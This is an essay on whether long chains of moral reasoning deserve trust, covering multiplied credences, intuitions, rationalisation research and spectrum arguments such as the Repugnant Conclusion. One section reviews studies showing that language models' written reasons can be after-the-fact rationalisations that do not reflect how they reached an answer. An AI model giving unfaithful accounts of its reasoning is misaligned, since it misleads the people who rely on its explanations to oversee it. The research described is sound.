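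Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. He grants that his figure is a lower bound, since the catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false, and that people find it hard to imagine learning that the earlier premises are true. But stating an argument in very few premises can hide how many things it requires. In his replies to Soares, he says that each argument has a true degree of conjunctiveness, the number of separate things that must be true, and that a good formulation captures it. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them does need to be split into separate premises. If one underlying fact would make several premises true, that fact should itself be a premise.

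Explicit numbers also help people see where they disagree. Soares's quick estimates for the first three of the six premises were 85, 100 and 90 per cent. Of these, he and Carlsmith differed most on the third, whether safe systems are much harder to build, and they could then argue about that. Carlsmith asked readers to treat his numbers as tentative, and in May 2022 he reported that his overall estimate had risen above 10 per cent.

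Kaufman defends the method from his experience of deciding whether to pay for cryonics. His first model had so many categories for "other" causes of failure that they alone gave a 75 per cent chance of failing, which he later corrected. He denies that he added stages to reach a negative answer, because he had wanted cryonics to work and had set the probability at which he would sign up before he built the model. He also points out that businesses routinely predict what share of visitors will become customers by estimating each step, which he says works much better than guessing the total. But a business can count how many visitors complete each step, and nobody can do that for moral premises.

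Anyone who alleges a multiple-stage fallacy therefore has to say which probabilities are too low. In the wild-animal argument, a critic could fairly say that 0.95 is too low for premise 1. It is much harder to say that 0.6 is too low for premise 2, because the best-known model of the balance between suffering and enjoyment turned out to contain a mistake. It is also much harder to say that 0.5 is too low for premise 5, because that premise requires a forecast of ecological side effects.

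### Steps that reduce error

If a painting passes through fifteen pairs of hands on its way to an auction, and there is a 99 per cent chance at each stage that the real painting is passed on, the buyer has about an 86 per cent chance of getting it. Someone about to spend millions will want an expert to inspect it. But the expert is fallible too, and if every fallible step adds to the risk of error, hiring one makes the buyer less likely to get the real painting.

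Roush (2013) argues in *Justification and the Growth of Error* that error need not grow with the number of steps. Checking a proof, asking a specialist, gathering more evidence and filling a gap in an argument all add steps, yet people do them expecting to make fewer mistakes. According to Roush, this seems paradoxical because people confuse the chance that every step is right with the chance that the conclusion is right.

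Roush's main example is a car mechanic called Terell, who says a driver needs a new battery. The driver thinks Terell is right 90 per cent of the time, and is 80 per cent sure of that assessment. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.72. But if the driver has misjudged Terell, the battery may still need replacing, and with no other information Roush puts that chance at one half. The total probability that the driver needs a new battery is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.82. If the driver knows that Terell's reliability is between 85 and 95 per cent even when the original assessment is wrong, the total is between 0.89 and 0.91, which is higher than the driver's 80 per cent confidence in the assessment.

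Filling a gap in an argument replaces a risky inference with safer ones. If a single leap has a 0.8 chance of being right, and three small inferences with a 0.97 chance each can replace it, the chance that all three are right is 0.91. The longer version may also expose a missing premise, as it would in the step from a claim about most wild animals to one about wild animals taken together. Roush adds that small steps don't help everyone, since an experienced reasoner may get bored or lost and make more mistakes.

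Double-checking helps only if the second check can catch what the first one missed. Suppose an inference has a 0.9 chance of being right, and a check catches half of all wrong inferences and never flags a correct one. An inference that passes one check has a 0.95 chance of being right, and one that also passes a second, independent check has a 0.97 chance. If the second check misses the same errors as the first, the chance stays at 0.95. That is why Roush recommends going through an argument in reverse order or giving it to someone else.

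Many long arguments instead use each conclusion as a premise for the next. Their reliability then depends partly on how likely each conclusion is to be true even if the premise before it is false. Suppose a reader has a credence of 0.88 in a claim, C, and the next claim, D, is 95 per cent likely if C is true. For D to have a credence of 0.88 too, it needs a chance of about 0.37 of being true if C is false. If that chance is only 0.05, the credence in D falls to 0.84, and another step of the same kind lowers it to about 0.81. Roush's rough estimate is more demanding. She thinks an argument keeps its reliability as it grows only if each line is, on average, about half plausible independently of the others.

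A mathematician's hunch often meets that condition, but a conclusion that almost everyone rejects does not, so the part of her account that would best support a long moral argument helps least when the conclusion is surprising. Roush similarly concedes that a proof whose every line seemed completely implausible on other grounds would not give anyone much security. Her argument still shows that the number of steps is a poor measure of reliability. A careful author who fills every gap and answers every objection writes more steps than a careless one and may deserve more trust.

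The expert helps the buyer because she can look at the painting itself, so her opinion doesn't depend on the honesty of fifteen earlier handlers. The nearest equivalent in ethics is to judge the conclusion directly. Most people who judge habitat destruction this way reject it at once, and anyone who wants to follow the argument has to explain why their judgment should count for so little.

### How much a sense of absurdity is worth

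Beckstead (2013), in *On the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future*, compares ethics with fitting a curve to measurements, where the points are our intuitions about particular cases and the curves are moral theories. A sufficiently wiggly curve will go through every point, but if the measurements are noisy, it will fit the errors too and predict new points badly. The noisier the data, the more a scientist should rely on simplicity and background knowledge, and the less on a perfect fit. Similarly, a moral theory that conflicts with a few of our intuitions may still be the best one.

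Beckstead thinks moral data are very noisy. Earlier generations were confident of moral judgments that now look appalling, and psychologists have documented many biases in human judgment. Impossibility results in ethics also prove that no theory can satisfy all of a short list of principles that most people find compelling, so at least one principle on each list must be false, however obvious it seems. Beckstead concludes that we should trust intuitions less, especially those that fit a known pattern of bias, and judge a theory by how it handles whole classes of cases instead of rejecting it over a few counterexamples.

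The size of the effect depends on how reliable intuitions are. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 in a theory and then considers a case where intuition contradicts it. If such intuitions are right 95 per cent of the time, whichever way they point, the credence should fall to 0.17. If they are right only 60 per cent of the time, it should fall to 0.73. Someone who thinks intuitions are this unreliable can find a conclusion absurd and still reasonably accept the theory behind it.

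But the premises rest on intuitions too. No experiment has shown that a life with more suffering than enjoyment is better not begun. If moral intuitions are unreliable in general, we should be less confident in both premise 3 and the verdict against destroying nature, and probably in everything else. Beckstead's comparison favours the argument only if the premises deserve more trust than the verdict.

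Random errors in moral judgment would differ from person to person, so the average verdict of many people would be fairly accurate. Almost everyone rejects destroying nature on purpose, so if they are wrong, they must share a bias. People enjoy forests, rarely see the animals that die young in them, and have trouble grasping very large numbers, any of which could plausibly bias them. A scientist can check a suspect instrument against a better one, but there is no better instrument for checking moral judgments. A critic can also find a possible bias behind almost any intuition.

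Most people think it right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push a man off a footbridge into its path to save the same five. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer argues that the reluctance to push is poor evidence that pushing is wrong. He cites brain scans by the philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene that linked cases like the footbridge to greater activity in areas associated with emotion. In his view, our ancestors could harm one another only at close range, so evolution gave us a strong aversion to that kind of violence and none to flipping a switch. He sees no moral importance in that difference, but he keeps the judgment that five deaths are worse than one, because he thinks it comes from reason more than from our evolutionary past.

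The philosopher Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the brain scans contribute nothing to this argument. Singer's claim that closeness is morally irrelevant is what discredits the reluctance to push, and that claim is itself an intuition. The evolutionary explanation is also hard to limit to the intuitions Singer rejects. Natural selection would explain our sense that suffering is bad at least as easily as it explains our reluctance to push people, and premise 1 of the wild-animal argument depends on suffering being bad.

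Michael Huemer believes that moral knowledge rests on intuition, but in *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008) he is willing to reject much of common morality, because emotion, culture and evolution can distort our reactions to concrete cases and our attachment to familiar rules. He puts more trust in formal principles, such as that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must also be better than the third. It is hard to see how believing this would benefit a society or help a gene spread if it were false.

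This proposal is more careful than distrusting intuitions in general, but it gives less support to most long arguments. Formal principles can show that several judgments are inconsistent without showing which one to give up. Few of the wild-animal premises are formal, and people accept the general ones without picturing everything they cover. The principles Huemer favours largely avoid this problem. "We ought to prevent great harm when we can do so at small moral cost" sounds close to certain until someone asks whether it obliges us to stop lions from eating zebras. We find the exceptions to such principles by looking at cases, which requires giving some weight to our intuitions about those cases.

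### Conclusions that once looked absurd

Around 1785, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote a long essay against punishing sex between men, which was then a capital crime in England. He went through the harms that other writers had alleged, including that it weakened men, led them to neglect women and reduced the population, and found that none of them justified the law. That left disgust, which he didn't think entitled anyone to punish people who were harming nobody. He never published the essay, which first appeared in full in 1978. England kept the death penalty for the offence until 1861 and didn't decriminalise it until 1967. Dozens of countries still criminalise sex between men, but in much of the world Bentham's conclusion is now ordinary opinion.

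He also wrote, in a work published in 1789, that what matters about an animal is whether it can suffer, not whether it can reason or talk. Most people today would agree that cruelty to animals is wrong because of what it does to the animals. A contemporary who dismissed both of his conclusions as absurd would have been wrong about both, and people who dismiss surprising conclusions today may be making the same mistake. To avoid it, the forum post *Future proof ethics* proposes aiming for decisions that will look better after a great deal of moral progress than the ones our "peer-trained intuitions" recommend.

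These examples come from a biased sample. People remember Bentham's essay because opinion later moved towards his view, and they have mostly forgotten the surprising arguments that never won acceptance. Suppose philosophers of his time produced 200 such arguments and 10 were right. If we now remember 8 of those 10 and 8 of the 190 that were wrong, half the arguments we remember were right, although the true rate was 5 per cent. Nobody has made such a count, and it would be hard to make one because many of the wrong arguments were probably never printed.

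Bentham's other work provides a small sample of his conclusions that doesn't depend on which ones later reformers chose to celebrate. In manuscripts from the 1770s, he defended torture in narrow circumstances. In 1797 he proposed that a private company should run a national network of workhouses, with the power to detain beggars and make them work. He reached both conclusions by his usual method of adding up pleasures and pains, and few people now think he was right about either.

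Even this way of scoring Bentham assumes that present opinion is correct. Judged by the opinion of 1785, his essay on homosexuality was one of the failures. Judged by present opinion, every argument with a conclusion that is shocking now is also a failure, so this scoring can't show which of today's arguments later generations will accept. It is also unclear how much the arguments contributed to the change in opinion. Bentham's essay can't have persuaded the many people who never could read it, and opinion also changed for other reasons, including the growing number of people who knew someone openly gay.

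A success rate of 5 per cent would still be a good reason to read surprising arguments carefully. A society that rejected all 200 unread would be right 190 times, but it would also go on hanging people for an offence that harmed nobody. The same rate would be a poor reason to believe any one of the 200 before examining it. Bentham's essay holds up well when examined because its argument has fewer dependent steps than its length suggests. Most of the essay consists of independent replies to objections, and the central argument needs little more than two premises: the act harms nobody, and the state should not punish acts that harm nobody. With so few premises, multiplying credences lowers confidence in the conclusion only slightly.

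## The case that the verdict comes first and the reasons after

Multiplying the credences of an argument's premises makes sense only if the author's verdict depends on those premises. On the third view of long moral arguments, the verdict usually doesn't, because the author reached it first and built the argument afterwards to rationalise it. Errors in the steps then can't accumulate in the verdict, which is as reliable as whatever produced it, however many steps the argument has.

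Someone who looks for premises to fit a verdict can complete a long argument even when the case is weak. Suppose an argument needs six premises, and each candidate premise independently has a 0.6 chance of looking acceptable. Someone who tries only one candidate for each premise has about a 0.05 chance of completing the argument. Someone who wants the conclusion and tries up to three candidates for each premise has about a 0.67 chance, so their finished argument is mainly evidence that they kept looking.

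If this view is right, changing or removing a step should seldom change the verdict, because the person will replace the step or do without it. A longer chain should also indicate a more motivated or skilful arguer, but it should not make the verdict more likely to be wrong. Most of the evidence bears on the first prediction, and it needs careful interpretation because a verdict supported by several independent reasons can also survive the loss of one.

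### Haidt's social intuitionist model

The best-known version of this view is the social intuitionist model, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). On his account, a quick intuition causes the moral judgment, and slower reasoning follows if someone asks for a justification. The person then reasons like a lawyer defending a client, while feeling impartial. Reasoning mainly affects other people, by changing their intuitions. Haidt allows that people sometimes reason their way to a verdict or change their minds through private reflection, but he thinks both are rare. He is describing how people judge, and he warns that following intuitions can have disastrous results in public policy.

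On this model, a moral verdict can produce the premise that is supposed to support it. In 1991, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and two colleagues reported that people who think life begins at conception generally oppose abortion, and concluded that the belief explained their opposition. Haidt replies that a gut feeling against abortion could equally well produce the belief about when life begins. In the same way, someone who loves wild places may find it easier to believe that most wild animals enjoy their lives.

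According to the 2015 review *Moral judgment as information processing*, moral verdicts can bias later reasoning even when the person has nothing at stake. Most research on motivated reasoning concerns flattering beliefs about oneself rather than verdicts about strangers.

### Moral dumbfounding

If people reach a moral verdict first and find reasons afterwards, they should be able to keep the verdict after losing the reasons. Haidt and two colleagues tested this in 2000, in interviews with about 30 students at the University of Virginia. In their best-known story, a brother and sister called Julie and Mark have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. When students condemned the act, an interviewer answered their objections by pointing to the details that seemed to rule out any harm. Many students ran out of reasons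 but still condemned it, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding.

The study never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that 20 per cent of the students approved at the start of the interview and 32 per cent at the end. So 68 per cent still disapproved, but the counterarguments had persuaded a net 15 per cent of those who disapproved at first.

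Royzman and colleagues suspected that the students had reasons the interviewer had disallowed. They ran a similar interview with 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. None of the 19 who heard the counterargument changed their verdict, and 15 of the 21 endorsed a statement like "I just know it's wrong." Yet none of the 21 believed that the act would be free of bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressured to drop their reasons, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur.

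In a further study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students three times over a semester. They counted a student as lacking a reason only if the student accepted both that the siblings' act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is acceptable when nobody is harmed. Fourteen students accepted both, and four of them had condemned the act. In interviews, one of the four explained that he had only been describing the social norm, another withdrew her verdict, and a third kept her verdict but gave up the principle about harmless acts. Only the fourth kept both the verdict and the principle, so the researchers put the rate of true dumbfounding at 1 in 53, or about 2 per cent.

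These results show that most people who condemn the siblings have reasons, but not that those reasons produced the verdict. Royzman and colleagues grant that people readily infer harm where they see wrong, so some students may have condemned the siblings first and expected them to suffer as a result. The student who gave up a principle to keep her verdict did what Haidt would predict, but a philosopher who revises a theory after a counterexample does the same.

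McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, say that Royzman's criteria wrongly exclude people at a rate of 50 per cent. They used a simpler measure, counting people as dumbfounded only if they chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Their four stories concerned incest, eating flesh from a corpse, pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five people, and stealing a drug to save one's wife. Half of 42 Chinese students chose that answer at least once, as did 89 of 181 Indian participants. The stories' average ratings changed little after three counterarguments, as the third view predicts.

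"At least once in four stories" is a generous measure. In the Indian sample, the rates for single stories ran from 11 per cent for the theft to 26 per cent for the trolley. Participants who claimed to have a reason also had to type it on the next page, so by the second story, anyone in a hurry could have learned that it was quicker to admit to having none.

An earlier paper by McHugh and others, *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, attributes dumbfounding to how people learn about taboos. Others condemn the act and then change the subject, so people learn the verdict without the reasons. This explanation fits incest better than the trolley case, which is hardly taboo. A verdict learned this way may still be good, just as a worker can be right to follow a safety rule without knowing which accident led to it.

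### Defending an answer one never gave

Dumbfounding experiments test whether people keep a moral verdict after their reasons for it are removed. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) instead changed the verdict to test whether people's reasons would change too. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles and others rated current issues, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

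The participants then turned back to the first page, read three of the statements aloud and explained their ratings. By then, a lightly glued slip carrying some of the original statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing a new version in which two of the three statements had been reversed. Someone who had agreed with forbidding surveillance now appeared to have agreed with permitting it. Failing to notice such a switch is called choice blindness.

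Participants accepted slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69 per cent of them accepted at least one. Three raters who didn't know the original answers assessed the participants' explanations. By their assessment, 53 per cent of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. The undetected reversals moved people's ratings by an average of 4.4 points, so these were not weakly held opinions. People noticed more often when their ratings were more extreme, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals when they had answered 1 or 9.

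These participants can't have been reporting the steps that led them to their verdict, because they had never reached it. Their explanations show how easily people produce sincere reasons for a position they believe is theirs. The result is also a problem for Haidt because, as Hall and colleagues point out, the reversed answers should have felt wrong if gut feelings had produced the original ones. But a survey in a park may not tell us much about convictions that people have defended for years. Among politically active participants, those who rated current issues noticed more reversals than those who rated abstract principles.

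The argumentative theory of the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber would explain such fluency. It holds that human reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others and judging their arguments. People should therefore be less critical of the arguments they produce for their own side than of those they hear from the other side. On this theory, reasoning works worst in the setting where someone writes a long moral essay alone, because the author has every opportunity to build a case and nobody to object. The essay's length is then evidence of effort and skill. The theory predicts that reasoning works better when people who disagree argue with each other.

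### Reasons that language models write before and after a verdict

With language models, experimenters can alter the reasoning itself. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and researchers commonly test this in three ways.

- **Truncation.** The experimenter cuts the chain short and makes the model answer at once. If a model that has written only premise 1 of the wild-animal argument already gives its final answer, the later premises probably had little influence.
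- **Corruption.** The experimenter inserts an error and lets the model continue from there. For example, premise 5 might now say that destroying habitat prevents no bad lives. A model that still recommends destroying habitat was probably not relying on premise 5.
- **Paraphrase.** The experimenter rewords the chain but keeps its meaning. If the answer changes, it depended on something in the text other than what a reader would take it to mean.

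Each test needs a baseline, and the results are also harder to interpret on moral questions. A model may keep its verdict after losing a premise because it has another good reason, just as an opponent of the death penalty would still oppose it after losing the argument about deterrence. If the verdict changes, the model has followed the altered text, but that doesn't prove that the original text produced the original verdict.

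Researchers at Anthropic led by Tamera Lanham ran tests like these in 2023, mostly on questions outside ethics. The chain of thought strongly affected the model's answers in some tasks and had little effect in others.

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) used a different method on moral questions. It varied whether the reasons came before or after the verdict, without altering the text. In each of 640 scenarios, a self-driving car's brakes had failed and the model had to choose which of two people or groups to save. The scenarios varied the number of people and their age, gender, social status and fitness. Another model sorted the stated reasons into 16 types, half consequentialist (about outcomes, such as the number of lives saved) and half deontological (such as treating everyone equally).

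On a scale from −1 (all reasons deontological) to +1 (all reasons consequentialist), reasons written before the verdict averaged 0.05 and those written after it averaged 0.23. The earlier average is close to an even split, although the abstract describes those reasons as favouring deontology. The shift towards consequentialist reasons is the firmer finding, and it means a model's explanation of a past decision is a poor guide to what it would have written beforehand. But asking for the explanation first also changes some verdicts, so some of the reasons being compared are for different decisions.

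Samway and colleagues suggest that models which decide first rely on patterns from training, such as associations with kinds of people, and then justify the choice by its outcomes. They found that reasons written before the decision correlated more strongly with how often a model saved the larger group than reasons written afterward did. They take this as a sign that reasons written first are more faithful, but grant that they can't establish causation. They never altered a chain of reasoning, so even reasons written first could defend an answer the model was already going to give. Madur found that thinking mode changes framework labels more often than verdicts, which raises the same suspicion.

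The models in Samway's study also changed frameworks with the subject. They cited outcomes most in choices between young and old, and deontological reasons most in choices involving gender. They may have been picking principles to suit their answers. But a thoughtful person who cares about both outcomes and fairness might switch in the same way, because age affects how many years of life a rescue saves and gender makes much less difference.

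### When reasons change minds

*Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, by the philosophers Victor Kumar and Joshua May, opens with the story of Megan Phelps-Roper. She grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church in Kansas, which pickets military funerals and denounces homosexuality, and left in 2012 after long exchanges with people she had met on Twitter. Their friendliness made her willing to listen, but she says she might never have changed her views without their arguments. Given the choice-blindness experiment, a person's own account of why they changed their mind shouldn't carry much weight. Kumar and May's better evidence comes from experiments.

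Some of it concerns what they call principle reasoning, which means applying a general principle to a case or revising the principle when a case conflicts with it. In one study they describe, participants tended to agree strongly with doing whatever saves the most lives in an emergency, but agreed less after reading about killing one person to give his organs to five patients. In another, people became more accepting of sex between siblings after reading an evolutionary argument that explained away the usual aversion. This should not have happened if arguments could not change the verdict on Julie and Mark.

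Arguments can affect behaviour too. Researchers gave some students an article against eating factory-farmed meat and others an article about charity, then tracked their meal voucher purchases in the campus dining hall. Those who studied the meat argument bought more meatless meals over the following weeks, and a later study replicated the result. The effect is small, as is the effect of philosophical arguments on charitable donations.

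More direct evidence comes from three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants, that compared thinking about reasons with relying on intuition. PsyPost reports that people who thought about reasons were more likely to oppose actions that caused harm and to support actions that prevented it.

Kumar and May also describe consistency reasoning, which means treating like cases alike. Someone who thinks it wrong to be cruel to dogs may look for a relevant difference between dogs and pigs, fail to find one, and change their mind about factory farms. Usually a friend prompts the comparison. Kumar and May explain part of the growing acceptance of gay people this way. Many people learned that someone they already admired was gay, and concluded that if nothing was wrong with this person, nothing was wrong with gay strangers either. Affection and familiarity could have produced the same change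 without any inference, and the decline in prejudice they cite is consistent with both explanations.

Part of this dispute is about what "reasoning" means. Haidt uses the word for thinking in steps, at least a few of which are conscious. Kumar and May include unconscious inference, so a person who condemns incest because it risks harm may be reasoning even if they can't state that reason. Both views could be right about the same person, if an unspoken inference produced the verdict and the spoken reasons came later. Haidt's narrower sense matters more for judging a written argument, because readers can check only the steps on the page.

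Kumar and May admit that principles are easy to use for rationalisation. People can interpret a principle strictly or loosely, and when several principles apply they can choose the convenient one. Their remedy is conversation between people who disagree but trust each other. Drawing on Mercier and Sperber, they describe a liberal and a conservative who each arrive with rationalisations. If both are open to good reasoning and alert to bad reasoning, they can end up living by the best argument either of them hears. They add that an argument may take years to have this effect, which is plausible but makes the claim hard to test.

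### A leaning that selects the steps

Neither side denies that people rationalise or that arguments sometimes change people's minds. The evidence fits a mixed account, in which a person's early leaning influences which reasoning steps they think of and how carefully they check them, but those steps occasionally overturn the leaning.

On this account, reasoning can be worthwhile even if it seldom changes a verdict. Suppose a person's first leanings on yes-or-no questions are right 60 per cent of the time, and that thinking overturns 30 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones. The share of correct verdicts rises to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 69 per cent. Yet 85 per cent of the verdicts stay the same, so an observer could easily conclude that the reasoning was for show. If thinking instead overturned 15 per cent of right and wrong leanings alike, just as many verdicts would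 change, but the share of correct ones would fall to 57 per cent. The benefit depends on whether wrong leanings are easier to overturn than right ones. Counting changed verdicts isn't enough to find that out, because we would also need to know which verdicts were right, and nobody has a way to check that for Julie and Mark.

The mixed account also changes where a reader should look for mistakes. If an author chose every step under the influence of one leaning, the errors will tend to favour the same conclusion, and the most likely fault is a consideration the author never looked for. The leaning needn't be popular. Almost everyone recoils from the conclusion of the wild-animal argument, so the argument hardly rationalises a common gut feeling. But someone committed to utilitarianism, or deeply distressed by suffering in nature, might accept premise 6 without searching very hard for a right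 or duty that would make it false.

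## Moral arguments built from many small steps

A reader who dislikes the conclusion of the wild-animal argument can dispute a weak premise, such as the forecast of ecological side effects. Spectrum arguments are harder to attack. They repeat one kind of small step dozens of times, and each repetition looks nearly certain, but most people find the conclusion absurd. Someone who distrusts long arguments has to explain how such good steps could go wrong, while someone who follows arguments wherever they lead has to accept the conclusion. Spectrum arguments are also harder than most to dismiss as rationalisations, because an author who uses the same step every time has little opportunity to choose convenient premises.

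The author describes a sequence of cases and argues that each is better than the one before. "Better than" is normally taken to be transitive, meaning that when A is better than B, A is also better than anything that B is better than. So the last case is better than the first, however many cases lie between them.

### Forty-four steps to the Repugnant Conclusion

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit showed that plausible premises imply that, for any world full of very happy people, a world with a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit could not accept this and named it the Repugnant Conclusion.

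One way to reach it starts with 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 100, on a scale where 0 is neutral and any positive number means a life worth living. Each step doubles the population and cuts everyone's welfare by 10 per cent, which multiplies total welfare by 1.8 (2 × 0.9).

| Steps taken | Welfare per person | Population | Total welfare (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 billion | 1 |
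| 1 | 90 | 20 billion | 1.8 |
| 10 | 35 | 10 trillion | 357 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 quadrillion | 127,000 |
| 44 | 0.97 | 176 sextillion | 170 billion |

Each step looks like a good trade, since it doubles the number of people and their lives are nearly as good. Anyone who judges a population by its average welfare will reject the first step, but most people who accept it will find it hard to say what is wrong with the thirtieth.

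If the steps are independent and a reader gives each a credence of 0.99, the product rule gives a credence of 0.64 that all 44 are improvements. With 0.97 for each step, that falls to 0.26, and the argument would be weak simply because it is long.

But the steps are not independent, because they all rest on the principle that doubling a population while lowering its welfare by a tenth makes things better, as long as the lives remain worth living. Suppose a reader has a credence of 0.9 in this principle and thinks that, if it is false, each step still has an independent 0.9 chance of being an improvement. The reader's credence in any one step is then 0.99, as before, but their credence in all 44 is 0.90. If the steps were independent, adding another 44 would lower the credence in all of them from 0.64 to 0.41, but this reader's would stay at 0.90. The number of steps hardly matters because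 the main risk, that the principle is false, is common to all of them. Someone who is sure that the conclusion is false therefore has a reason to doubt the principle itself.

Such a person can still find each step very likely. If they are certain of transitivity and give the conclusion a credence of 0.05, the chances of error in the 44 steps must add up to at least 0.95, or about 0.02 per step. They can therefore be about 98 per cent confident in every step and still be nearly sure that at least one is wrong. They can't be 99 per cent confident in every step, because the chances of error would then add up to only 0.44, and the conclusion would deserve a credence of at least 0.56.

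### Accepting the conclusion

Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, argues for the Repugnant Conclusion in two steps. World A has one million people at a welfare of 100. World A+ has the same people at 101, plus 99 million others at 1. World Z has 100 million people, all at 3. He argues that A+ is better than A because the original people gain and the newcomers have lives worth living. He then argues that Z is better than A+ because its total and average welfare are higher and everyone is equally well off. He concludes, by transitivity, that Z is better than A.

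Nobody can reject this version for being too long. If the Repugnant Conclusion is false, something most people believe about populations is mistaken, and the 44 steps only spread that mistake out.

An informal online survey, *Confidence in the premises of the Repugnant Conclusion*, asked people for their credences in three premises closely related to Huemer's. The median answers from 14 respondents were 85.5, 90 and 98 per cent, which multiply to about 75 per cent. Only six respondents also gave a credence in the conclusion. Their median was 27.5 per cent, the same as the median product of their credences in the premises. These six apparently doubted the premises more than the group as a whole did, and the sample is too small to show what people in general think.

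Huemer also tries to explain why the conclusion seems false. When we compare the two worlds, we may be imagining which one we would rather live in, and that preference is no evidence of the value of all the extra people. We also can't picture very large populations, and we are bad at estimating compound growth. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half 50 times, would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. The 44-step argument involves 44 doublings, so we may underrate its last population in the same way.

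This explanation also weakens some of the support for the later steps. Nobody can picture the difference between 88 sextillion people and 176 sextillion, so nobody can check the last step by imagining it. We accept it because it resembles the early steps, and the two sides disagree partly about whether the resemblance is close enough.

Huemer grants that it is sometimes reasonable to reject an argument without finding its flaw. For example, we know that things move even if we can't solve Zeno's paradoxes, which seem to prove that motion is impossible. But he thinks the case for revising an intuition is strong when it conflicts with other firm intuitions, when bias could explain it, when several independent arguments count against it, when no good theory supports it, and when the opposite view has a simple explanation. He thinks the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion meets all five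 conditions.

The rival theories do have serious problems. Suppose a world has one million people at a welfare level of 100, and someone can add either one person at −1 or a million people at 1. The unhappy person leaves the average almost unchanged, while the million slightly happy people lower it to 50.5. A theory that ranks worlds by average welfare therefore implies that it is better to create the unhappy person.

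Huemer's claim to have several independent arguments is less convincing, because all four rely on the assumption that adding a life barely worth living makes the world better. Anyone who denies this assumption can reject all four.

### Denying transitivity

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin think every step in some spectrum arguments is correct and the conclusion is false, so they reject transitivity. Their main examples concern pain. Carlson quotes one of Rachels's examples in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*. It begins with a year of excruciating agony, followed by 100 years of slightly milder pain, then 10,000 years of slightly milder pain still, and so on for 25 steps, until the pain is mild but lasts 10⁵⁰ years. Each experience seems worse than the one before, because a hundredfold increase in duration outweighs a slight reduction in intensity. Yet Rachels judges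 the final experience better than the first. Temkin thinks that a hangnail, however long it lasted, would be better than two years of torture.

Denying transitivity keeps all the judgments people find compelling about particular pairs, but Huemer gives the standard objection to it, called the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who now has A, will pay a little to swap A for C, a little more to swap C for B, and more again to swap B for A. They end up where they started, with less money. A defender of Rachels and Temkin can reply that it isn't always rational to take the better of two options, but Huemer thinks nobody has given a reason for this apart from the denial of transitivity itself.

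In *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, Nebel (2018) constructs similar sequences from combinations of good and bad experiences. He argues that anyone who rejects transitivity must then say that something good is worse than something that isn't good, which he considers impossible. In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield (2013) warns that denying transitivity probably leads to scepticism about practical reasoning. If every option is worse than some other option, no one can work out which to choose by comparing them in pairs.

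Some philosophers try to make the denial of transitivity less mysterious by suggesting that an outcome's value depends partly on what else is available. Outcome A may then be better when the alternative is B than when it is C. Handfield replies in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that the most plausible versions of this idea make intransitivity possible but don't show that it occurs.

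Anyone who denies transitivity must also explain why the comparison changes at one step rather than another. Suppose they compare every world in the 44-step sequence directly with the first. If the second world is better than the first and the last is not, then somewhere a world that is better than the first is followed by one that is not, although the two differ no more than any other neighbours. Huemer reports that Rachels noticed the same consequence of his own view of pleasure, on which pleasures just above some intensity could outweigh an hour of ecstasy if they lasted long enough, but almost identical pleasures just below it never could. *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity* (2018) likewise argues that there is strong reason, independent of transitivity, to reject the combination of claims that generates these paradoxes.

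### Steps that never reach the end

Binmore and Voorhoeve (2003), in *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox*, keep transitivity and deny that Rachels and Temkin have shown anything wrong with it. They compare Rachels and Temkin's argument with Zeno's paradox about a race between Achilles and a tortoise. Each time Achilles reaches the tortoise's last position, the tortoise has moved further on, so it seems he can never catch it. The mistake is to assume that he can never complete infinitely many stages.

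Arguments of this kind about pain or populations may fail if the steps keep getting smaller. Suppose that, at any level of welfare, *some* small cut is worth accepting for a larger population. If the first acceptable cut is 10 points, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, welfare falls from 100 towards 80 but never reaches it. Every step is then an improvement, but the steps never lead to lives barely worth living.

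Carlson replies that this depends on how one reads the premise. If the premise is only that each level has some cut worth accepting, the cuts can shrink from one level to the next. He finds a stronger premise just as plausible, that a cut of one fixed size is worth accepting at every level, and the sequence then reaches the end in a finite number of steps. He adds that people can probably distinguish only finitely many intensities of pain, in which case the steps can't keep shrinking forever.

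The population argument cuts welfare by a fixed proportion, a tenth, at each step, and the 44th step takes it below 1. Someone who resists the argument by saying that welfare can approach a certain level but not pass it has to hold that, at some point in the sequence, a tenth becomes too much to give up and only smaller and smaller cuts are acceptable from then on. That makes the level very important, and it is hard to see why any particular level should be.

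### A step that fails

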